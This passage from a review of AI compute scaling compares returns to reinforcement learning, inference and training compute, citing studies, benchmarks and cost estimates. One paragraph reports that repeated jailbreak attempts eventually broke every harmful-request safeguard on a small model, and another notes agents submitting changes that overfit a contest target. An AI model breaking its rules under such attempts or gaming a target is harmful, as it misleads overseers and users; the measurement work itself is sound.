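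Comparisons of public models also reflect differences in base model, training problems and test settings. Ord partly answers this objection by arguing that if Sonnet 3.7 started from a better base than Sonnet 3.6, reinforcement learning contributed even less than 6 points on MATH. Similarly, he argues that when successive generations of reasoning models are compared, gains from other sources would make reinforcement learning look better than it is. This reply works for changes that raise scores at every answer length, but not for a change that helps only with long answers or for a difference in test settings, which could bias the result either way.

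### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a task with more inference, using that inference often seems more efficient than doing more reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, so for those tasks the gain from reinforcement learning has no equivalent in inference compute.

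The reply's main criticism is that the 10,000 figure comes from a few points on charts whose axes lack numbers. The complaint about the axes is weak because Ord had already found a labelled version. The reply is right that there is little data, and all of the training curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

Epoch AI also argues that the slope has probably improved since o1 and o3, because OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny share of training costs. Developers have also since built better and more varied training tasks. Epoch AI cites Khatri's results, in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used.

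Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so long answers that are expensive today should soon be cheap. This weakens Ord's claim that the burden on users will last, but it doesn't directly show how much another unit of reinforcement learning compute improves a model.

### What controlled experiments found

The study that Epoch AI cites used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Khatri and colleagues tracked its pass rate R, the average share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they kept out of training. They fitted the curve

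R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, about the value the paper reports for its final method, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times.

The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the next 50,000. Three repeated runs of the same method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

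Some changes to the method raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO, a common formula for the update, with either of two newer formulas also raised it substantially. Larger batches and longer answers gave a slower start but a higher ceiling. The largest improvement came from a bigger model, which overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Changing how the loss was averaged or the scores were rescaled mainly affected speed, as did reducing the time chips spent waiting.

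This division is less firm than it looks. When Khatri's team undid the improvements in their finished method, ScaleRL, one at a time, the ceiling barely moved in any test. Going back to DAPO lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, so getting from 10% to 90% of the gain requires multiplying compute by 12 instead of 9. But the same change had altered the ceiling in a weaker method.

These curves are much steeper than Ord's. With B = 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 4 times the compute, rather than 10,000 times. But Khatri's formula describes one model training on one fixed set of problems, and the gains from those problems soon level off. To go further, a company has to find new problems, train a larger model or allow longer answers. OpenAI's line may span several such changes. If so, returns could be steep within each run but still poor over several generations.

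Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three base models to find the best way to divide a compute budget among problems per step, attempts per problem and number of steps. The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, but only up to a point. In one set of runs it levelled off at 512, although they tried as many as 2,048. They expect this kind of saturation whenever the base model and the problems stay the same.

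The returns to reinforcement learning compute also depend on how much pretraining came first, at least in models of up to 1 billion parameters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Before saturation, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added a constant number of points, and models with more pretraining gained more points per increase. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

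Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to split a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, which suggests that its returns aren't negligible compared with pretraining's. However, their largest pretraining runs used about 1/9,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

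The result also depended on how many attempts the model could make. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. More pretraining often improved that second measure more than reinforcement learning did. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning was greater reliability on puzzles that the model could already solve occasionally. On hard puzzles, it also made the model more likely to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it made wrong moves more likely too.

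Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found logarithmic returns to compute in two video games. The study rated programs by Elo, the chess rating system, counting the program with the higher score on the same level as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, the program with ten times the compute would win about four times out of five. The trend held at up to 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law.

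The compute spent on a single run may not even determine the quality of the resulting model. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, combined the parameters of two saved versions of a model from the same run, which took about 40 seconds on one chip. The combined model scored 54.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50.8% for the best of 19 saved versions. The test has 30 problems and each was answered four times, so the difference is four correct answers out of 120. The average gain across nine mathematics tests, 2.1 points over the stronger of the two versions, is better evidence, though the model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

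### The ratio today

Ord's ratio is a reasonable reading of o1 and o3 on competition mathematics. If better methods have since doubled the slope for reinforcement learning while the slope for inference stayed the same, 100 times the inference compute would now be worth about 100 times the reinforcement learning compute, not 10,000 times. Epoch AI's argument makes a shift in that direction likely, but Epoch AI gives no measured value for newer models. Epoch AI also notes that the ratio could be less favorable to reinforcement learning than Ord's, because he mostly counted longer reasoning and left out other uses of inference, such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

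There is also little reason to expect one fixed ratio. Khatri's and Cheng's results imply that it worsens as a model exhausts a set of problems, while Shen's imply that it improves with more pretraining. A developer that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would need about 50 times its total training compute to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute at the lower figure, and about 5,000 times at Ord's.

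## How much does a model improve when it gets more compute per task?

Extra inference compute can raise a model's success rate almost in proportion to the compute, add a roughly constant number of percentage points per tenfold increase, or have no effect. Which of these happens depends mostly on how likely a single attempt is to succeed and whether there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer.

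A model can use extra compute on a task in four main ways. It can write longer reasoning before it answers. It can attempt a problem many times while a checker, such as a set of software tests, looks for an attempt that works. If there is no checker, the user can take the most common answer. A model can also work as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a command line and reacting to the results. Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyse, because a short formula gives their returns.

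### Repeated attempts with a checker

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt and makes k independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a problem with p = 1%, this gives:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |

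The first tenfold increase multiplies the success rate by 9.6. The gain is almost proportional because two of the ten attempts rarely both succeed. The next tenfold increase multiplies the rate by 6.6, and the one after that by only 1.6, which brings it close to 100%. For any small p, getting from a 20% to an 80% chance takes about seven times as many attempts.

Under the formula, more attempts don't help when p is zero or effectively zero. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved none of the problems in a set of competitive programming tasks, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

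### Why whole tests improve more slowly

A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, which changes the shape of the curve. Take an invented test in which a model's chance per attempt is 10% on a quarter of the problems, 1% on another quarter, 0.1% on a third and 0.01% on the last. The share of problems solved at least once is then:

| Attempts | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
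| Share solved | 2.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 68.2% | 90.8% |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 23 to 25 percentage points to the score. The returns look logarithmic, even though no single problem behaves that way, because one group of problems after another goes from mostly unsolved to mostly solved. Raising the score from 20% to 80% now takes about 270 times as many attempts, rather than seven times as many.

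Brown and colleagues found similarly slow curves on real tests when they measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given bug, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them.

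Weak models gained the most from repeated attempts. Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, solved 0.02% of the programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. It solved roughly 350 times as many problems with 10,000 times the attempts, an elasticity of about 0.64. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on the MATH competition problems. Some of that gain could come from lucky guesses, since only the final answer has to match.

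Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out which mixtures of problems produce these curves. Brown's results often follow a power law,

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b).

When the success rate is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the failure rate, so halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts. That is twice as many when b = 1 and 16 times as many when b = 0.25.

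Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a law appears for large k when the density of very hard problems, those with p near 0, is proportional to p^(b − 1). For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). They also showed that, under mild conditions, no other kind of distribution of problems gives this result.

The data fit this account. On each of 128 MATH problems, the Pythia models' chance of failure fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, while the average failure rate followed the slower power law. The same happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The exception was Meta's small Llama 3 8B, where the average failure rate of jailbreaks fell faster than a power law allows. Every one of the 159 harmful requests eventually worked on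 that model, so no group of very hard cases slowed the fall.

A flat benchmark curve can thus hide steep returns on individual problems, and someone who cares about one problem needs to know p for that problem. Models can also be unable to solve the hardest problems at all. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled repeated runs of GPT-5 and other 2025 models on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 showed that it would not solve many more problems with 100 more attempts, and the share of problems solved by at least one model seemed likely to level off below 70%.

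### Choosing an answer without a checker

Coverage is useful only if someone can find the correct attempt. Software tests can identify it for code, and a proof checker can for formal mathematics. For most other work the user has to choose, and the simplest method is to take the most common answer.

If a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 2%. Adding attempts makes the vote more likely to produce the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. The score on a whole test therefore levels off at the share of problems for which the most common answer is right.

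Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick out the right answers by voting and with reward models, which are separate models that score each answer. Even with a hundred times the compute, the largest gain in accuracy from either method was less than one point, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

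### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons for longer ought to use extra compute better than one that makes repeated attempts, because it can build on its earlier steps and correct its mistakes, while each new attempt starts from scratch.

The o1 charts are weak evidence that o1 gains more from extra compute than a model does from repeated attempts. The logarithmic returns that Ord reads from the inference chart look much like those of Brown's repeated attempts, and Forethought notes that the chart alone can't distinguish o1 from brute force. Ord guesses that o1 does better, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop a method that was no better than brute force. The scoring also suggests this, since Brown's curves count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, whereas o1 had to commit to one answer.

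When returns are logarithmic, each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost. Ord estimated in early 2025 that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would take around five years to offset the cost of the thousandfold extra compute in o3's most expensive ARC-AGI runs.

Longer reasoning can make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, had to build new tasks to find this effect, because accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high as reasoning grew longer. They counted a decline in accuracy only if it exceeded 2% and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Tasks on which larger models are known to do worse mostly did not get worse with longer reasoning, which suggests that increasing model size and lengthening reasoning reduce accuracy for different reasons.

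Training affects how much reasoning a model can benefit from. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models that answer questions about sound. Without special training, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning grew longer, and after ordinary reinforcement learning it was erratic. A method that also rewarded good reasoning steps raised accuracy to 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, which the model reached with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Extending the same chain of reasoning beyond such a peak uses more compute without improving accuracy.

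### Bigger budgets for recent models

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far. The team, mostly at AISI, tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

The models worked on five benchmarks. TerminalBench has 86 command-line tasks. The team used 12 problems from FrontierMath and 100 tasks from each of the other three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a model grades against doctors' criteria). It also reanalysed AISI's earlier data from 71 hacking challenges and one long simulated cyberattack, which brought the total to 12 models.

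Each model made five runs at each task under two feedback conditions. In one, it received a mark of correct or incorrect for each answer, or a partial score on HealthBench, and a fully correct answer ended the run. In the other, it received only a note that its answer was saved. Both conditions allowed up to 999 answers per run, but a run stopped if three answers in a row meant the same thing. When the record of a run became too long, a summary replaced the earlier steps so the model could continue.

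The table gives the average gain over the compute budgets that published tests usually allow. The figure after ± is the spread. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
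| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench shows little gain in the fourth column only because its usual budget was already close to the limit. All six models tested on it were still improving when they ran out of tokens, as were all ten on the hacking challenges. On HealthBench, by contrast, 625 times the usual budget barely raised scores, and every model levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that answering its questions may depend on what the model knows, but the grading or the set-up could also be hiding improvements.

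Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam rise on average, but the spread in the gains is nearly as large as the average gain. The FrontierMath estimate is especially unreliable because each of its 12 problems is worth 8.3 points and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The scoring also counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered results on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, but not on SWE-Bench Pro. The gains in the table are therefore closer to coverage than to what a user with no way to check the answers would get.

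Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. A user with a hard question and no answer key can't give the model that feedback. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the benefit of resubmission came within three answers. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating itself, not because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget would have done little for those runs unless the model had found something new to try.

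McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Ten runs raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where the team counted above-median scores as solutions. On the other three benchmarks, the difference was 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the largest budgets, because an agent needs enough tokens in each run to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one.

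Newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, and it rose with each generation on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis. Reliability, the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, rose on five. The number of tokens needed for a solution fell on only four. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations, because some of the newly solvable tasks take a long run.

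### A bigger task or a harder push?

Rising compute per task doesn't always mean diminishing returns. A person also needs twice as long for a task that is twice as large.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) builds on this point using the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR measures a task's length by how long human experts take to do it, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from that length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

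Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" to mean spending more relative to human cost in order to increase success. He doesn't count an agent spending twice as much on a task that takes a person twice as long, because its cost relative to the person stays the same. In one of his examples, doubling the time horizon takes eight times the compute, so the agent becomes four times as expensive relative to a person. After three such doublings, it is 64 times as expensive. This kind of scaling is worthwhile only until hiring a person is cheaper, a limit that doesn't apply when an agent takes on larger tasks at a constant relative cost.

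Ord had already estimated these costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. He divided an agent's cost by the hours a person would need for the same task. At their cheapest points, the agents ranged from $0.40 to $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more close to their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. That is close to the rate in Greenblatt's example. o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were partly estimates.

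In his reply to Greenblatt, Ord pointed out that in the early part of these curves, the time horizon appears to grow even faster than in proportion to compute. On a chart with both axes logarithmic, a slope of 1 means that doubling the compute doubles the time horizon. Ord estimated by eye that some of the early slopes were 5 or more. At a slope of 5, doubling the compute would multiply the horizon by 32.

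Greenblatt answered that METR had produced the low-budget points by cutting agents off early. An agent that submits its work only at the end scores nothing if it is cut off halfway through its budget, but it might have done quite well if it had planned for the smaller budget. The curves therefore understate what a small budget can achieve and exaggerate the early returns, and Ord accepted this.

Greenblatt's charts illustrate his distinction with invented data. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents handling larger tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ord's estimates suggest otherwise, since agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, but the correlation was weak and came from a handful of models. Settling the question would require runs in which agents know their budget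 from the start.

### When a person becomes the better buy

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare agents directly with human experts on problems where the aim is to improve a number. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and an expert achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of them and used an AI model to review the code changes, then estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. This is probably too low, because it leaves out the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas.

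Six AI models then tried to beat the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, each with up to $10,000 and 32 chips. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found none when it repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached about 1%.

The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars, then nearly stopped. We can work out where from METR's alternative estimates of human cost. GPT-5.5's expenditure horizon, the spending at which it and a person have gained the same amount, is $2,300 if people need $2,500 per 1% gain and $9,400 if they need $10,000. GPT-5.5 must therefore have gained 0.92% by $2,300 and only 0.94% by $9,400. At METR's main estimate, a person with $9,400 would have gained about 3.8%.

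The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected several that fitted the contest's target too closely, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a more efficient set-up would have been cheaper. METR doubts it would have increased the final speedup, because the curves were already flat.

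### Unsolved mathematics at fixed and open budgets

Repeated attempts should work well in formal mathematics, since a program can check every proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026, from the hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, in one attempt limited to $300 and 72 hours.

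OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A pricing mistake gave Astra a larger budget than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch AI had to guess Astra's prices before OpenAI published them, and guessed about half the real level. The attempts that ran out of money had therefore spent $545 to $572. Within this larger budget, Astra solved a third conjecture for $405, but the official score excludes that solution.

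Epoch AI then made many more attempts with Astra, most of them with larger budgets and some with a different set-up. The total number of solved conjectures rose from two to five, while spending on compute rose from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000. The average cost of a solution therefore rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. These figures are a poor guide to the best possible returns, because some of the money was spent on solving the same conjectures again.

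The repeated attempts show that the conjectures varied widely in difficulty. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three more in some attempts but not others, at costs from $363 to $1,384. It failed in all 172 attempts on a further 56. Other efforts solved at least some of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. That count mixes different models, methods and budgets, so it doesn't measure the returns to compute.

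The value of giving Astra more attempts depends on how small its chance of success is on each one. If it has a 1% chance per attempt on one of the remaining conjectures, it needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of solving it, which would cost about $21,000 at $300 each. If the chance is 0.01%, it needs about 6,900 attempts, which would cost about $2 million. Astra has failed only two to five times on each conjecture, so either chance is possible.

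## How much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute?

Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute usually takes about 5 to 100 times as much inference compute, where it is possible at all. The factor depends on the technique, the task and how good the model already is, so the ratio between the returns to the two kinds of compute isn't constant. A constant ratio can be a fair approximation over a limited range.

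### A nearly constant rate in a board game

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns claiming cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. These programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations and using a neural network to evaluate positions. Training improves the network's evaluations, while extra inference compute lets the program examine more positions.

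On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the inference compute. The relation was a straight line on logarithmic axes. If T is training compute and I is inference compute, programs of equal strength therefore satisfy

T^1.18 × I = constant,

because 10^1.18 is about 15. Cutting T tenfold requires 15 times the inference compute, and cutting it a hundredfold requires 225 times. The line ends where the search has shrunk to a single position, since a program can't search less than that.

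Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, repeated and extended the Hex experiments and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. In their fit, weak programs needed about 40 times the inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, averaged over the range in which the tradeoff was possible. Programs close to perfect play needed only about 5 times as much. A bigger network can't reach perfect play without search, so search becomes more valuable near that level. At perfect play no tradeoff is possible, because a single combination of training and inference compute uses the least of both.

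### Why substitution stops at both ends

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at techniques from other areas of machine learning. The last column of this table converts their ranges into the factor of inference compute that corresponds to a tenfold change in training compute.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute | Inference factor per tenfold of training |
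|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16× | 5× | 4 |
| Pruning (deleting the least important parameters and retraining) | about 10× | about 10× | about 10 |
| Searching more positions in Hex | 40× | 40× | 5 to 40 |
| Many attempts, few of which can be checked | 10× | 28× | 28 |
| Many attempts, all checked automatically | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100 |

The first two techniques use more training compute to reduce inference compute, and the last two do the reverse. The report's rule of thumb is that, for most language tasks, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

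Forecasters sometimes use a simpler one-for-one rule. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), for example, assumes that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. The difference between this rule and the other estimates is small for small changes in compute but compounds over large ones. Making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute would take 1,000 times the inference compute under the one-for-one rule, about 3,400 times at Jones's rate, and a million times at the top of the range in Villalobos and Atkinson.

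Few techniques can trade training compute for inference compute over that wide a range. Suppose a chart plots training compute against inference compute per task, both on logarithmic scales, with a curve through all the combinations that perform equally well. The actual curves are roughly L-shaped, not the straight diagonals that a constant exchange rate would produce. Each has a short diagonal stretch between two arms, and along the arms, more of one kind of compute saves almost none of the other.

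Chinchilla's formula explains the part of the tradeoff curve where training compute is high. Reducing inference compute requires a model with fewer parameters, which has to be trained on more text to reach the same loss. On Besiroglu's refit, a model with half the compute-optimal number of parameters needs 2.5 times the text and 26% more training compute. A model with a fifth of the parameters needs 70 times the text and 14 times the training compute. Below about a seventh, no amount of text is enough, because the loss due to the small number of parameters exceeds the compute-optimal model's entire reducible loss.

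Extra attempts stop helping when the model has almost no chance of success or the user can't recognise the right answer. Villalobos and Atkinson saw the second limit in data from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming. Its success rate levelled off when it could submit only 10 of its attempts, but kept rising when a checker could test every attempt. The millionfold range in the table comes from the case with the checker. Villalobos and Atkinson have little confidence in that figure because they had to extend their formula to twice the range of the data. Coverage did level off in a set of mathematics results from another model, Minerva.

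Combining techniques can extend the range over which inference compute can replace training compute. In Hex, varying both network size and the amount of search gave a range close to the sum of their separate ranges. Villalobos and Atkinson expect more overlap in most combinations, and estimate the total range at two or three orders of magnitude.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to spend the same total compute on mathematics problems. One was to train a model with about 14 times as many parameters as a smaller model, on the same amount of text, and take a single answer from it. The other was to keep the smaller model and let it revise its answers, or search among many answers using a scoring model.

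The size of the smaller model's inference budget depends on how much people will use it. Let R be the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in pretraining, both before any extra inference. A model with M times the parameters costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token to run. For the totals to match, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

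M + 3 × (M − 1) / R.

With M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give:

| R | Smaller model's inference compute, relative to its own single answers | Relative to the larger model's inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× | 18× |
| 0.79 | 63× | 4.5× |
| 22 | 16× | 1.1× |

The smaller model with extra inference generally did better on easy and medium questions and at low values of R. The larger model usually won on the hardest questions and when R was high. A high R means the model is heavily used, which leaves little extra inference compute for each question. At R = 22, the smaller model had only 1.1 times the inference compute to make up for a 14-fold gap in training, whereas Jones's rate for Hex would require about 22 times.

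Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one. Their comparison favoured the smaller model in one respect, because the larger model had more parameters but no more training text, and a developer with 14 times the training compute would get a better model by increasing both. The smaller model's strategy also depended on knowing how hard each question was, which takes considerable inference compute to estimate.

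### The rate among recent models

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tried to estimate from public test results how much inference compute replaces a given amount of training compute. The paper came out of a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could get around such a limit if inference could cheaply replace training.

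The analysis grouped test runs by the model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens generated. It averaged the ten best scores in each group, then estimated how many tokens models in each range of training compute needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

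The main result is that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires roughly 25 times as much inference compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is only 1.16 orders of magnitude.

Both figures also count tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so the ratio in inference compute is 14.4 / 3.2, or about 4.5. That is 0.66 orders of magnitude, below the range of one to two orders of magnitude in Villalobos and Atkinson, although the post presents its result as agreeing with theirs.

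The conversion is uncertain because developers don't always scale parameters and training text together. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day. The larger one used about 9 times the training compute but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion). If that ratio of 1.4 were typical, the 14.4 would become about 10.

The tenfold gap in training compute is approximate too. Each band covers a factor of 3.2, so models in two bands nominally ten times apart could differ by anything from 3.2 to 32 times, and for most closed models the training compute is itself an estimate. The result also covers only one score on one test.

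More seriously, the data are observational. A model trained with little compute may score well partly because it is recent and uses better training methods, and the analysis would then attribute some of that gain to inference compute. A proper measurement would need models that differ only in training compute, each tested at many token budgets.

The two gpt-oss models come closer to such a test. The larger one scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points per tenfold increase in tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more. Each gain per tenfold increase is estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, and the ratio between two gains can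 be large because the smaller model's gain is close to zero.

The rate at which inference compute replaces training compute varies when models gain different amounts from extra inference. Suppose that with 10,000 tokens, a large model scores 30 and a small model scores 25, and that each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points for the large model and 2 for the small one. To reach 30, the small model needs 2.5 tenfold increases, or about 3 million tokens. To reach 40, which the large model scores with 100,000 tokens, the small model needs 7.5 tenfold increases, or more than 300 billion tokens.

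Ruiloba Portilla found that on harder tests, the larger gpt-oss model tended to improve faster than the smaller one as both got more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point in the post that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the gpt-oss results and those of Snell and colleagues suggest the opposite.

### Dividing a lifetime budget

A developer who wants a given quality with the least total compute must also consider how much people will use the model. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so total inference compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens.

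Large companies pass such totals quickly. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (Erdil, 2024) starts from a statement by chief executive Sam Altman that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a modern model took around 10 trillion tokens, which used as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. By this rough estimate, a year of inference used about as much compute as training one model.

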